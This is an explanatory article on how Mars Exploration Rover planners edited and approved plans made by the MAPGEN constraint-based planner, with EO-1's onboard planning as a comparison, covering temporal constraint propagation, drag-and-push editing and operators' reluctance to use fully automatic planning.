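# How Mission Operators Edit and Approve Machine-Generated Activity Plans for Mars Rovers and Earth-Observing Spacecraft

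## The daily planning problem for a rover or an observing satellite

In activity planning, people on the ground decide what a spacecraft will do over the coming day or days, and when. The result is an activity plan, a kind of timetable in which, for example, a camera takes a panorama at 11:00, the robotic arm moves at noon, and the radio turns on when a relay satellite passes overhead. Engineers then write the commands that carry it out. Traditionally, people scheduled the activities themselves. In January 2004, two NASA missions, a pair of rovers on Mars and a satellite photographing the Earth, began using software that could schedule activities on its own, subject to explicit rules about time, energy and safety. On both missions, people still had to direct the planning and take responsibility for plans that the software had partly written.

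### Two missions

Spirit and Opportunity, the twin solar-powered rovers of NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission, landed on opposite sides of the planet on 3 and 24 January 2004, California time, to look for evidence of past water. Spirit went to Gusev Crater, which may once have held a lake. Opportunity went to Meridiani Planum, where the mineral coarse-grained grey hematite was a possible sign of past water, according to the PDS Geosciences Node, part of NASA's planetary data archive. Each rover had cameras and a thermal spectrometer on a mast, and a microscopic imager, two more spectrometers and a rock-grinding tool on an arm. Mission designers expected dust on the solar panels to end the work after about 90 sols (Martian days of 24 hours and 39 minutes). But gusts of wind kept clearing the panels, and both rovers were still working five years later, when *A Retrospective Snapshot of the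 Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) described how the team ran them. Efforts to contact Spirit ended in May 2011 and efforts to contact Opportunity ended in February 2019, according to Malin Space Science Systems, a contractor on the mission.

Earth Observing-1, or EO-1, was a NASA technology satellite. NASA launched it on 21 November 2000 to try out new Earth-imaging instruments over a single year and ended up flying it until 30 March 2017, by which time, Via Satellite (2017) reported, it had provided more than 92,000 images. Its two main instruments were Hyperion, a spectrometer that records the ground in many narrow bands of wavelength, and the Advanced Land Imager, which *The Earth Observing One (EO-1) Satellite Mission* describes as the forerunner of an imager on a later Landsat satellite. From January 2004, according to JPL's *Space Technology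 6 Technology Validation Report*, EO-1 also carried software that could revise its own plan in orbit. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions.)

Rover and satellite planning differ mainly in how much planners can know in advance. A satellite's orbit fixes when it can photograph a given place. EO-1 flew in a near-polar orbit that repeated its ground track every 16 days and gave it at least five chances in that time to observe a given target. Its planners could therefore work out well ahead when it could observe a volcano or a lake, though not whether the volcano would be erupting. Most of their problem was choosing which requests got which passes.

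A rover's opportunities depend on where it stopped the day before, and a drive may fall short because the wheels slip on sand under a layer of dust. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble*, by Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, gives two more examples of uncertainty: nobody can predict exactly how much energy a drive will use or what a freshly dug trench will contain. Only the rover's radio schedule is predictable in the way a satellite's opportunities are. Engineers can compute months ahead when the Earth will rise over the rover's horizon and when the relay orbiters will fly over. The orbiter teams or the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of tracking antennas, could still shorten or cancel a pass.

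### One sol, from downlink to uplink

A signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to travel to a Mars rover and back, which rules out steering by joystick. The rover team sent one load of instructions for a whole sol. Late in the Martian afternoon, the rover transmitted its data and went to sleep, and the team had until the next Martian morning to decide what it should do. "We work the Martian night shift," Deborah Bass of JPL said in Popular Science's *Riding Along With the Mars Rover Drivers* (2012). For the first months, the staff lived on Mars time. Because a sol is 39 minutes longer than an Earth day, someone who started at noon on Monday started at 12:39 on Tuesday and 1:18 on Wednesday.

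Engineers and instrument specialists on the downlink shift first examined the new data to establish whether the rover was healthy and what now surrounded it. The science meeting followed. Parke and Mishkin (2005), in *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*, charted a typical day in which about 66 people attended this meeting for two hours. Most were scientists from theme groups such as geology and atmospheric science, and all had ideas about the next sol. The meeting took place while the first two shifts overlapped, so the people who had read the data could answer questions from the people about to write the commands.

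Scientists requested activities, which are units of spacecraft work with a start, an end and some settings, such as grinding the surface of a rock for 30 minutes. At that stage, they had only rough guidance about the sol's resources, the limited quantities that activities use, such as battery energy. The mission therefore encouraged them to request more than would fit, since a short list might have left sunlight or time unused. Energy and onboard data storage were usually the tightest limits, and both were uncertain. Dust in the air changed how much power the panels made, and the volume of data an orbiter could collect depended on its path across the sky and the direction the rover happened to be facing.

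On Spirit and Opportunity, the Tactical Activity Planner (TAP) then merged these requests with the engineers' needs, such as a heater test or a period of standing still while the rover relayed data to an orbiter. The TAP was responsible for producing the day's plan and used MAPGEN, a planning program from NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL. The finished plan had to fit the available resources and obey all applicable flight rules, which are mission rules for safe operation. One such rule is that the arm must never move while the rover is driving.

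Plans contained far more activities than the list of requests suggests. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues point out in *MAPGEN* that a drive requires the onboard computer to be on. The computer draws a lot of power, so the planner cannot leave it running. Cold hardware needs warming before it will work, and each heating period is an activity too. Once MAPGEN had broken every request into its parts and added the supporting work, one plan held between the high hundreds and the low thousands of low-level activities.

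Once scientists and engineers had accepted the plan at an approval meeting, specialists turned it into sequences, the low-level commands that the rover executes. For a drive, rover planners wrote a series of short moves, each followed by a check on progress and safety, with branches for what to do if a check failed. Payload uplink leads handled the commands for individual instruments. A tactical uplink lead followed the whole process through each of the later shifts. The Planetary Society's *Sisters Are Doin' It for Themselves* lists all of these roles on a single rover's team, under a mission manager. Scripts then joined the sequences, and a simulation checked for timing errors and broken rules. During the first months, a third shift took over before the final review, after an hour-long face-to-face handover. Parke and Mishkin, one of whom worked on the mission at JPL, considered the late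 handover a risk because it came so close to the deadline, but also a benefit because a fresh team reviewed the commands before they were sent to Mars.

The whole cycle had to fit into 19.5 hours, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues. Parke and Mishkin say the work took about 18 hours early on. *Choosing Mars-Time* (Bass, Wales and Shah, 2004) gives a planned length of 19 hours and reports that the average had dropped to 8 by the start of the extended mission. A traditional deep-space mission took weeks to turn new data into new commands. The faster pace required a large staff. Parke and Mishkin count roughly 300 surface staff, against 178 for Mars Pathfinder, the 1997 mission from which the team borrowed much of its routine.

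It would be easy to credit the later speed-up to the planning software, and the JPL account does not really support that. Activity planning for one sol took up to four hours at first. Five years on, Barrett and colleagues report, the team often planned as many as three sols in under 45 minutes, largely because of an Excel spreadsheet. After months of operations the staff had learned which blocks of activity recurred and where they fell relative to the radio passes, and they put those blocks into a template with a running estimate of energy. An engineer could fill in this "skeleton plan" in less than 15 minutes. It told the scientists how much they could reasonably ask for, and what reached MAPGEN afterwards was usually close to workable already. The full planner had been too detailed for that first rough pass. (There was also a price for leaving Mars time. On weekday Earth shifts, a rover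 with a two- or three-sol plan could drive only once in that period.)

### Planning by hand

Before MAPGEN, people made the plan and software checked it. A planner chose a time for each activity, ran a simulation and read a report of the flight rules the plan broke. JPL's tool for this was APGEN, which several missions had already used and which later became MAPGEN's user interface. APGEN stored each activity at a specific time. It could calculate effects such as battery drain over the day and flag combinations of activities that the mission had forbidden, but it could not use those results to repair the plan.

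It also did not record how activities depended on one another. If the scientists wanted two measurements within ten minutes of each other and the planner moved the first to the afternoon, the second stayed in the morning until someone remembered to move it.

Ai-Chang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. With the older kind of tool, the user can put the picture anywhere, say at 11:00, and learns afterwards that the time is wrong. The user then moves it, perhaps on top of another activity, and has to check again. When the tool enforces the rule during editing, the user cannot move the picture past 10:30. Correcting one activity is easy, but a thousand activities that share a battery, a computer and an arm require many rounds of placing and checking, and the plan is due the same night.

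MAPGEN was meant to shorten that loop. It combined APGEN with EUROPA, a constraint-based planning engine from NASA Ames. According to a 2004 release in SpaceNews, the work took three years and cost $3.25 million. The release also includes an estimate from mission personnel, relayed by MAPGEN's developers, that the software raised the science return by 20 to 40 percent. No method is given for the estimate, and no rover operated without MAPGEN for comparison, so the figure is best read as the impression of people who liked the tool.

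### Why the team rejected a fully automatic planner

In textbook automated planning, an operator loads the goals and starting conditions, presses a button and waits for a complete plan. Bresina and colleagues, who developed MAPGEN, write that the mission found this "unacceptable" for two different kinds of reason.

The TAP was responsible for the activity plan. Mission safety rested on a series of checkpoints, and at one of them the TAP had to present the plan to a room of scientists and engineers, defend it and sign off on it. In early user tests, people found plans built entirely by the software too hard to analyse in the time they had. The paper gives no numbers from these tests, but there is some reason to believe the finding because it is unfavourable to the developers' own planner.

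Much of what makes a plan good was never in the software. Scientists had preferences about when to make observations and which cuts would hurt least when energy ran short. Engineers cared about the overall shape of the battery's charge through the day and how hard a plan would be to turn into sequences. The developers judged it infeasible to express all of this formally and have a planner use it effectively. Aghevli and colleagues, some of whom had worked on MAPGEN, add that decisions about what to drop were often negotiated. A scientist might give way today in return for more of the rover's time on a later sol, a trade that a program given only today's requests cannot make.

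Better software could weaken the second reason by capturing more of the preferences. It would weaken the first reason less, because a TAP who has to defend a plan needs to understand it, no matter how good the plan is.

The MAPGEN team chose mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and an automated planner build a plan together and either can change it. The operator steered the planning and judged the plan's quality. The software enforced the constraints continuously in the background and placed activities automatically only when the operator requested it. Unlike some mixed-initiative systems, MAPGEN did not pause during planning to prompt the user for help.

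JPL took a different approach on EO-1, using its own planners, ASPEN and CASPER. CASPER, the version that flew aboard the satellite, is built around the ground planner ASPEN (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004). The table lists these tools alongside the ones NASA built for later Mars missions.

| Tool | Built by | Mission | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGEN | JPL | Several spacecraft, then as MAPGEN's user interface | In use before 2004 |
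| MAPGEN, with EUROPA | NASA Ames and JPL | Spirit and Opportunity | From January 2004 |
| ASPEN | JPL | EO-1, on the ground | Before and alongside CASPER |
| CASPER | JPL | EO-1, aboard the satellite | From January 2004 |
| SPIFe, with Europa 2 | NASA Ames | Phoenix lander | Launched 2007 |
| SPIFe, with Europa 2 in the original design | NASA Ames | Curiosity rover | Planned for 2009, landed 2012 |
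| Onboard planner, with ground tools for checking its plans | JPL | Perseverance rover | Landed 2021 |

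## How MAPGEN stored a plan and let operators move activities

MAPGEN could stop an operator from dragging a picture past 10:30 because it stored both the picture's start time and its relations to other activities, such as the heating the camera needed first or a drive that had to wait until the picture was done. From these relations, the software calculated how far each activity could move and which others had to move with it. Operators mostly worked with these relations by dragging boxes along a timeline. The software saved them a lot of checking, but they could not always tell from the screen why an activity had stopped or shifted.

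### Times as variables

Bresina and colleagues give the example of the rover's panoramic camera heater, which must be on for 25 minutes from 8:00. An ordinary planning program would directly store the start as 8:00, the end as 8:25, the state as on and the duration as 25 minutes. EUROPA, the planning engine inside MAPGEN, instead stored a variable for each of these and added constraints that gave each variable its value.

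Writing the heater's times as constraints is roundabout if they are fixed, but useful if they are still open. Someone can delete the constraints that set the start to 8:00 and the end to 8:25, and keep one that puts the end 25 minutes after the start. The plan then contains a heating period of the right length with no fixed time. A plan like this, in which times and settings are variables linked by explicit constraints, is called a constraint-based plan.

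Constraints can also link one activity to another. *MAPGEN Planner*, written by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues before the landings, gives the rule that a camera must be on and warm before it takes a picture. Suppose the heating for the picture that must start between 10:10 and 10:30 has to end no more than ten minutes before the picture, to keep the camera warm (the ten minutes are made up for this illustration). The heating can then end between 10:00 and 10:30, and because it takes 25 minutes, it can start between 9:35 and 10:05. If the operator sets the picture for 10:20, the heating must start between 9:45 and 9:55. Nobody has to enter either range of start times, because both follow from the constraints.

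EUROPA recorded both activities and conditions as intervals with a start and an end. A condition might be that a computer is on or a camera is off. The model could therefore require the computer to be on during a drive.

### From constraints to allowed ranges

EUROPA used a simple temporal network (STN) to calculate ranges for a whole sol. An STN is a set of time points, such as the start of a drive or the end of a heating period, with a minimum, a maximum or both on the time between pairs of them. A clock time such as 10:10 can be expressed the same way, as the time since the start of the plan.

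Barrett and Starbird's *Drudgery Relieving Commands for Mixed Initiative Planning* gives a small example of what a computer can work out from such a network. Four activities, A to D, last 5 minutes each and run in that order. B must start no more than 10 minutes after A starts, and nothing can start before minute 0. The only limit entered specifically for D's start is that it must follow C. From these limits, the computer can calculate that B cannot start before minute 5, C before minute 10 or D before minute 15, and that D must start at least 15 minutes after A starts, although nobody linked the two directly.

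Working out these consequences is called propagation, and it can also be done backwards from a deadline. If D in the example must start by minute 40, then C must start by minute 35, B by minute 30 and A by minute 25.

| Activity | Earliest start | Latest start, with the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25 |
| B | 5 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 35 |
| D | 15 | 40 |

The table describes each activity separately. It allows A to start at minute 25 and B to start at minute 5, but not in the same schedule. After anyone picks a time for one activity, the software must propagate again to give correct ranges for the rest. A plan that leaves the ranges open is called a flexible plan, and it represents a family of fixed schedules, each with a single time for every activity.

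A program turns each limit into two inequalities. "B starts 5 to 10 minutes after A" becomes B − A ≤ 10 and A − B ≤ −5. Adding such inequalities along a chain gives a limit on the two activities at its ends, and the smallest total is the tightest limit. Finding it is the same as finding the shortest route between two places, except that some of the distances are negative. If a loop of limits adds up to less than zero, no schedule can satisfy them all. In the four-activity example, a request that D start within 12 minutes of A creates such a loop, because 12 − 5 − 5 − 5 = −3.

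This check is fast and its answer can be trusted, which is unusual for the general technique it uses, arc consistency. *Practical Planning Part I*, a tutorial by Jónsson, one of MAPGEN's developers, describes the technique. The program looks at two linked variables, removes any value of one that has no acceptable partner in the other, and repeats this across the network until nothing changes. In most constraint problems, values can survive this process even though no solution exists. For example, suppose three variables must all differ and each can only be 1 or 2. Every pair passes the check, but there is no solution because two of the three would have to be equal.

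If every variable in a simple temporal network still has a range after propagation, at least one valid schedule exists. Bresina and colleagues point out that every time within a range belongs to at least one such schedule. Operators could therefore safely drag an activity anywhere within its range, because the software could find valid times for the rest.

By Jónsson's count, a plan had up to 3,500 low-level activities, each with a start and an end, so the networks were large. MAPGEN's developers cite the Bellman-Ford algorithm for checking consistency. It finds shortest routes from a single starting point, which takes much less work than finding them between every pair of points.

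### Flight rules, scientists' requests and the planner's own choices

The network's constraints came from three groups. One group, which Bresina and colleagues call model constraints, applies to every plan. Some of these define activities. When MAPGEN broke a request into smaller parts, it added constraints to keep the parts in the right positions relative to the whole. Other model constraints are flight rules that keep two kinds of activity apart.

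Daily constraints applied to a single sol's plan and expressed the scientists' requirements for it. Measurements of how much light the atmosphere was blocking might have to be at least 30 minutes apart. Ai-Chang and colleagues give the example of a drive to a particular rock that has to finish before 13:30 local Mars time. Nobody could write these constraints into the software before launch, because they depended on what the rover had found and what the scientists wanted to do about it.

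The planner added the third group itself because a simple temporal network cannot represent a choice between two orderings. The arm and the wheels must not move together, so either the drive starts after the arm stops or the arm starts after the drive stops. The network can hold either constraint, but not "one or the other", so MAPGEN had to choose one to get a network it could check. The developers called the chosen ordering an expedient constraint, and Bresina and colleagues say the choice is arbitrary.

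Each pair of incompatible activities doubles the number of possible arrangements. Ten pairs allow 1,024 combinations of orders, though many will contradict each other. Checking one arrangement is easy, but finding a good one can take a long search. Barrett and Starbird note that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Once the planner had chosen an order, the network enforced it as strictly as a safety rule or a scientist's request, and an activity could not move past it.

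### Two plan databases and a separate constraint editor

According to Jónsson's account of the project, the mission asked for help in late 2000, rejected an initial offer of automated planning, and accepted the idea only after prototypes and demonstrations in 2001. One condition was that the new software use APGEN as its front end, so the mission did not adopt EUROPA as a complete planning tool.

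APGEN's plan database stored one fixed time per activity and could not hold EUROPA's variables, constraints and ranges, so the developers kept both databases and wrote a synchroniser to pass changes between them. When an operator dragged a picture-taking activity to a new time, the change started in APGEN. EUROPA calculated how it affected other activities, and the synchroniser sent the new times back to the screen. Changes could also start in EUROPA, for example when the planner inserted an activity.

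APGEN simulated battery charge and other effects, which EUROPA could not do. The simulation needed exact times, because a heater that might run at 9:35 or at 10:05 has no definite effect on the battery at 10:00. So although EUROPA reasoned about a family of schedules, the system always had to pick one of them to display and simulate.

EUROPA could not propagate through a plan that broke a constraint, because the ranges it needed would not exist, so the underlying plan on Spirit and Opportunity had to be consistent at all times. Operators could make arbitrary edits in APGEN, so MAPGEN included a procedure that adjusted the plan afterwards to remove any inconsistency. The consistency requirement caused several of the difficulties that operators had with moving activities.

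APGEN's interface had no convenient way to enter daily constraints either, so the developers wrote a separate program, the Constraint Editor. It read the current activities and constraints, let users add, change or delete constraints, and passed the result to MAPGEN. According to Jónsson, the editor was one result of a cut in MAPGEN's scope in 2003. A mission test that August, five months before landing, still turned up problems with its use.

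Entering constraints was one of the slowest parts of the daily process. *Interactive Planning Tools*, a NASA Ames Research Center fact sheet, says that the team created thousands of them each day. Steve Squyres, who led the mission's science team, asked a human-computer interaction group at Ames to cut the time from over an hour to less than ten minutes. The group built a graphical editor that ran in a web browser. The fact sheet reports that the group met the target but gives no timings.

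Two features help explain how the editor could save so much time. Users could apply a constraint to whole sets of activities at once. If each of ten activities must come before each of twelve others, the plan has 120 separate relations, but a person thinks of them as one request. The editor also let people enter some constraints, look at the result and come back to change them, instead of requiring a complete list at the start. The Ames group chose this approach after watching how users worked.

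### Dragging an activity

The simplest way to change a plan was to drag an activity earlier or later, which Bresina and colleagues call a constrained move. While the operator dragged, MAPGEN kept the activity within the range that constraint propagation allowed. When the operator let go, MAPGEN shifted dependent activities as far as needed to make the schedule valid again.

If the four activities from before, without the deadline, start at minutes 0, 7, 14 and 20, the operator can select B and C and drag them 6 minutes later, to minutes 13 and 20. After the first minute of movement, the end of C reaches the start of D, and the software begins pushing D later. After three minutes, B is as far from A as the 10-minute limit allows, so the software begins pulling A along. The four activities end up starting at minutes 3, 13, 20 and 25.

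The calculation behind such an edit can be very short. In Barrett and Starbird's proposed version, the software first works out the limits between every pair of activities, including pairs that nobody linked directly. It then checks each activity the operator did not select, leaving it in place if its current time still satisfies the limits and otherwise moving it to the nearest allowed time. Because the limits already account for long chains of activities, the program does not have to trace the effects of a move from one activity to the next.

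Barrett and Starbird of JPL wrote their paper partly to criticise MAPGEN, which makes their praise for this feature more credible. They say that enforcing constraints during editing was arguably MAPGEN's most used feature, and that operators very much liked the constrained move. Ai-Chang and colleagues, who helped build the software, claim that the moving boxes gave users "tactile feedback" on the limits. For example, an operator could learn that a picture had an hour of slack by moving its box until it stopped.

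### Pushing activities and changing their order

Once the planner had put two activities in order, an operator could not drag the first past the second, because the ordering constraint stayed in force and pushed the second activity later. Suppose the plan has arm work from 10:00 to 11:00 and a drive from 12:00 to 13:00, and the planner has decided that the arm work goes first. If the operator drags the arm work to 11:30, it ends at 12:30, so the drive is pushed to 12:30. Dragging the arm work to 13:00 pushes the drive to 14:00.

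Sometimes this was what the operator needed, since it kept an agreed order intact while making room for something else. When the operator instead wanted the arm work to happen after the drive, MAPGEN had a second command, the super-move, which removed the ordering decisions until the move was finished. The operator could then move the arm work past the drive to 13:00 and leave the drive at noon.

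A super-move is a small piece of replanning. The old decision to put the arm first no longer applies, so MAPGEN has to choose an order again for activities that cannot overlap, and the new order may affect other activities nearby. Daily constraints and flight rules still apply. If the scientists had asked for the arm to photograph a patch of ground before the rover drove away, the operator could not use a super-move to reverse the two.

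The super-move was added late, in July 2003 according to Jónsson's list of software deliveries, three months after the TAPs first used MAPGEN themselves in a test. *MAPGEN Planner*, the description from that year, still lists better control over propagation and over the separation of incompatible activities among the team's unfinished work. The early tests plausibly prompted the new command, although Jónsson gives only the dates.

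Pushing caused trouble even after the landings. Barrett and Starbird report that operators often wanted to start a plan by placing activities one after another, while staying free to reorder them later. They could slide each activity by hand until it met the one before. It was quicker to put the activities in roughly the right order and then drag the right-hand one so that they bunched together. This only worked if the activities were of types that could not overlap, because otherwise they would slide over one another without pushing.

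The trick also failed when the chain reached a communications session. Many activities could not overlap with a session, and the session could not move because it depended on when an antenna or orbiter was available, so the chain stopped there. Some operators deleted the session, moved the chain past the gap and put the session back. Barrett and Starbird call this highly unintuitive, since these sessions were usually the only fixed points in the plan, and forgetting to restore one would have been a major mistake. Even swapping two activities often meant deleting one, moving the other and reinserting the first.

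The super-move seems suited to at least the last of these problems, so it is odd that Barrett and Starbird do not mention it. Operators may not have trusted it to leave the rest of the plan unchanged, or they may have found two quick deletions easier to follow. Neither their paper nor the one by Bresina and colleagues reports how often people used each command.

The two critics had some stake in the argument, since Starbird had co-written a 1998 paper on APGEN and they were proposing a set of editing commands that did not need an automated planner. But MAPGEN's own developers agree with a good part of the criticism. Bresina and colleagues report that users sometimes wanted to work temporarily with plans that broke rules, and to stop the software from changing certain parts of a plan. The developers had designed a way to switch constraints off and on again, but never got the chance to build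 it.

Barrett and Starbird's solution was to check which constraints a plan currently satisfies and enforce only those. If an operator drops one activity on top of another, the software stops enforcing the constraint that separates them but keeps enforcing the rest. Once the operator moves them apart, the software can enforce that constraint again. A flaw in the morning's activities would then not prevent anyone from using constrained moves in the afternoon. The drawback is that violations can remain in the plan, so somebody has to notice and repair them before the plan goes any further.

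They also propose commands for common adjustments. A "jump" moves the selected activities until they are about to start pushing or pulling another one, and a "hop" moves them only until two start or end times line up. Other commands space out groups of activities or rotate their order. None of these commands involves a search, so each always has the same effect on a given plan, and operators can learn what to expect.

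### Choosing which schedule to show

After every edit, MAPGEN had to choose one fixed schedule from those the flexible plan allowed. Giving every activity its earliest possible time would be the easiest method, and it always produces a valid schedule in a simple temporal network, but it would be very frustrating to use. If an operator had left a gap before the afternoon drive, the next edit would close it, because no constraint required the gap.

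MAPGEN avoided this by keeping a reference schedule, a list of preferred times that the software tries to stay close to. The reference schedule does not have to satisfy the constraints, so it can contain times that are impossible together. After an edit, the software brings the displayed schedule as near to it as the constraints permit. The procedure works through the plan one activity at a time:

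1. Propagate all the constraints to find the allowed range for each start time.
2. Take one activity. If its preferred time is within its range, use that time. If not, use the nearest end of the range.
3. Propagate again, because fixing this activity may have narrowed the ranges of others.
4. Go on to the next activity, until every one has a time.

For example, suppose activity T1 lasts 15 minutes and must finish before activity T2 starts. T1 may start between minutes 15 and 25, and T2 between minutes 30 and 45. The preferred start times are minute 20 for T1 and minute 30 for T2. Each is within its allowed range, but the plan cannot use both, because T1 would run until minute 35.

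If the software begins with T1, it starts T1 at minute 20, which is allowed. Propagation then raises the earliest start for T2 from 30 to 35. T2's preferred time of 30 is now too early, so the software starts it at 35, the nearest allowed time. If the software begins with T2, it can use the preferred time of 30. T1 must then finish by minute 30, so the software starts it at 15, the latest allowed time.

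Both schedules are valid, and each places one activity five minutes from its preferred time. They differ only because the software considered a different activity first. The method is greedy, meaning it makes the best available choice at each step and never reconsiders an earlier one.

In this example, the order affects only which activity moves, but in a larger plan it can also affect the total amount of movement. Suppose three measurements, which can all run at once, must wait for T1 to finish, and each has the same range and preferred start as T2. If the software begins with T1, all three measurements shift to minute 35, a total change of 15 minutes. If it begins with one of the measurements, only T1 moves, to minute 15, for a total of 5 minutes. Bresina and colleagues describe the displayed schedule as being as close as possible to the one the user had before. If closeness means the total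 change in start times, choosing times one by one does not guarantee that. It does give a fast answer that usually leaves most of the plan unchanged, and an operator in the middle of a drag probably needs speed more than the smallest possible change.

MAPGEN updated the reference schedule continually as the plan changed. When an operator moved an activity, its new position became the preferred one, and later edits kept it there unless a constraint made that impossible. Dragging the activity back would therefore not necessarily undo all the effects of the first drag. In the earlier example, moving the arm work to 11:30 pushed the drive from noon to 12:30. Because 12:30 then became the drive's preferred time, returning the arm work to 10:00 would not move the drive back to noon.

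The planner used the same reference schedule to guide its ordering decisions, so activities tended to stay in the order in which the user had roughly placed them. The schedule could record a preferred start time but little else, so it could not record, for example, that three measurements should be as far apart as possible.

Like the super-move, support for preferred times came with the July 2003 delivery. Jónsson also recalls that a late problem with user acceptance made the team change how it displayed times. The two are probably connected, in which case the operators' reaction influenced where each box appeared on the screen.

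### What operators saw and what stayed hidden

On the screen, a plan looked much as it would have in APGEN alone, each activity a box on a timeline with a single start time. An operator could see that a picture was set for 10:20 but not that it could run at any time from 10:10 to 10:30. The operator found that range only by dragging the picture until it would go no further.

The ordering decisions were harder to discover. Bresina and colleagues call them "hidden" constraints, in contrast to durations and daily constraints, which the TAP could be expected to know about. Suppose a picture cannot be moved past 11:00. A scientist may have asked for it before then, it may depend on a drive that cannot start any later, or the planner may have placed it ahead of another activity hours ago only because one of them had to go first. In the last case the operator is free to change the order, but all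 three limits feel the same when the operator drags the activity.

Many of the decisions also concerned low-level activities inside larger ones. Two scientific observations that seemed unrelated on the timeline could affect each other because a step in one could not overlap with a step in the other. The planner might have ordered those steps while inserting a third activity. To find out why an edit had failed, an operator could ask for a nogood, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but during planning a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints.

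## How operators built the plan in steps and got it approved

At the start of a planning session, most requested activities were not yet in the plan, so operators could not drag them. MAPGEN kept them in a holding area called the hopper. The TAP had to add as many as would fit and then explain the result to the people who had requested them. MAPGEN had three planner commands for adding activities, and TAPs rarely used the most powerful one.

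### Three commands for filling the plan

"Plan all" came closest to the push-button planning that the mission had rejected. The planner took every request in the hopper and, with no further help from the operator, searched for a plan that achieved as much science as possible.

With "plan selected goals", the operator picked some of the requests, and the planner added them to the existing plan while keeping every constraint satisfied. Bresina and colleagues describe the command as planning an item "and everything related to it", so an operator who selected a picture did not have to add the camera's heating separately.

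"Place selected goals" worked on a single activity. The operator selected it in the hopper and gave it a rough time, and the planner looked for a valid plan that put the activity as close to that time as possible. Suppose the operator requests a 10-minute picture at 11:00, but arm work that cannot move or overlap with the picture runs from 10:30 to 11:30. The picture could start at 10:20 or 11:30, and 11:30 is closer to the requested time. If 11:30 were impossible for some other reason, the planner could still place the picture at another time, because the rough time only guided the search.

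| Command | What the operator chose | What the planner chose | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing beyond starting the search | Which requests to include, their order and their times | Rare |
| Plan selected goals | A set of requests | Their order and times, and which of them to reject | Frequent |
| Place selected goals | One activity and a rough time | The nearest time it could find | Not reported |

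Operators could also "un-plan" activities, which sent them back to the hopper. A TAP who removed a panorama to save energy could easily put it back if a later change left energy to spare.

Besides storing activities in the hopper, operators could lay them out there at rough times and then ask the planner to complete the plan, which the developers call sketching. The rough times went into the reference schedule, so the finished plan tended to resemble the sketch.

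### How the planner searched and when it gave up

When an operator inserted a request, MAPGEN first added the low-level steps and supporting work. It then applied the constraints on all these activities and propagated them through the plan. Sometimes this produced a contradiction, and the request failed before the planner tried any start times. Otherwise, the planner chose an order for each pair of activities that could not overlap, propagating the constraints again as it went. It favoured the order that kept activities closest to the reference schedule.

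Some of these choices left an activity with no possible time, so the planner had to backtrack, undoing a choice and trying an alternative. The simplest backtracking programs always undo the latest choice first, which wastes effort if a much earlier choice caused the problem. EUROPA could return directly to an earlier choice that had contributed to the contradiction.

Even with this shortcut, a search could take a long time. Suppose a request has three steps in a fixed order, and none can overlap with any of twelve activities that already run one after another. Each step can go before, between or after the twelve activities, which gives 13 positions and 455 ways to place the three steps. Propagation rules out many of these at once, but the planner may have to try a good number of the rest, and then do the same for the next request.

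An operator could not wait for that. MAPGEN therefore limited the effort it spent on each request according to the request's priority. The planner counted each backtrack against the top-level activity, the request as the scientists had made it, even if the trouble came from a minor step inside it. Once a request reached its limit, the planner rejected it and went on with the others. A global timeout limited the whole search.

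The trade-off was that MAPGEN's search was not complete, so it could miss a plan that existed. Ai-Chang and colleagues explain that the planner could drop a low-priority activity when the search seemed to be making no progress, without first trying every option. A rejected request might therefore have been impossible to fit, or the planner might have stopped searching too early. The screen showed the same result in both cases, but a TAP who had to tell a scientist why an observation was missing would have wanted to know which had happened.

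### Why an early insertion could block a later one

Building the plan a few requests at a time had its own weakness. Suppose the scientists want the rover to brush the dust off a rock (A), photograph the clean spot (B) and then hold an arm-mounted instrument against it for a long measurement (C). In the Constraint Editor, they specify that A comes before B and B before C. They don't specify that A comes before C, since that follows from the other two.

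The operator inserts A and C first and leaves B in the hopper. MAPGEN starts enforcing an activity's constraints only when it tries to insert that activity, so the only rule linking A and C at this point is that they cannot overlap, because both need the arm. The planner can therefore schedule them in either order, and in this example it puts C before A.

The operator then selects B. MAPGEN enforces B's two constraints, which together require A to come before C, but the planner has already decided that C comes before A. No schedule can satisfy all three requirements, so MAPGEN cannot add B, even though the sol may have hours to spare and all three activities would have fitted if the planner had started with A. Bresina and colleagues say a new activity's constraints often clashed with earlier ordering decisions in this way.

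The operator could fix this by un-planning C, inserting B and then putting C back, or by using a super-move to carry C past A. Either way, the operator must first work out that C is the problem, even though the request that failed was to insert B.

The initial reference schedule made such failures less common because it gave preferred times to the requests in the hopper as well as to those in the plan. If those times put the brushing (A), the picture (B) and the measurement (C) in the right order, A's preferred time came before C's even while B was still in the hopper. The planner kept activities close to their preferred times where possible, so it would place A before C, with a gap for B to be added later.

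This worked only as well as the preferred times did, and those could not account for an idea that came up halfway through the session. If a scientist thought of the picture after the TAP had placed the brushing and the measurement, the earlier schedule would have left room for it only by luck.

### Which commands the operators used

The developers reported that "plan all" produced plans with close to the highest possible number of science observations. TAPs still rarely used it, because its plans "tended not to have an intuitive structure", as Bresina and colleagues put it, and were hard to explain in the approval meeting. The plans also often did poorly on preferences and other measures of quality that nobody had encoded in the model.

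Instead of "plan all", TAPs often used "plan selected goals" on a few requests at a time. Repeating this until the hopper was empty gave a similar result, so the quality of the search cannot have been the main objection to "plan all". The difference was the size of the steps. An operator who inserted four observations could look at what had changed, adjust it and remember why, whereas one who inserted everything at once had to reconstruct a long list of decisions with the meeting approaching. Working in steps also meant that operators had a complete, valid plan at almost any moment, which was reassuring when they had a deadline.

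In a 2013 conference talk, *The Challenges of Interactive Science Planning*, David Smith listed a significant gain in science return and the usefulness of plan editing and constraint propagation as good results. The bad result was that operators rarely used automated planning.

Smith's summary goes further than the 2005 paper, because "plan selected goals" is automated planning too. He may have had only the "plan all" button in mind, since his slides list an "auto-plan button" separately from the editing features. Or operators may have relied less on the search as the work became routine, which would fit how JPL staff described their process in 2009. It is hard to decide between these readings because neither account includes a count of commands. Smith worked at NASA Ames, where MAPGEN's planner came from, so he had no obvious reason to play down its success. But he was arguing for a new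 research programme, and a planner that people avoided was a good starting point for that argument.

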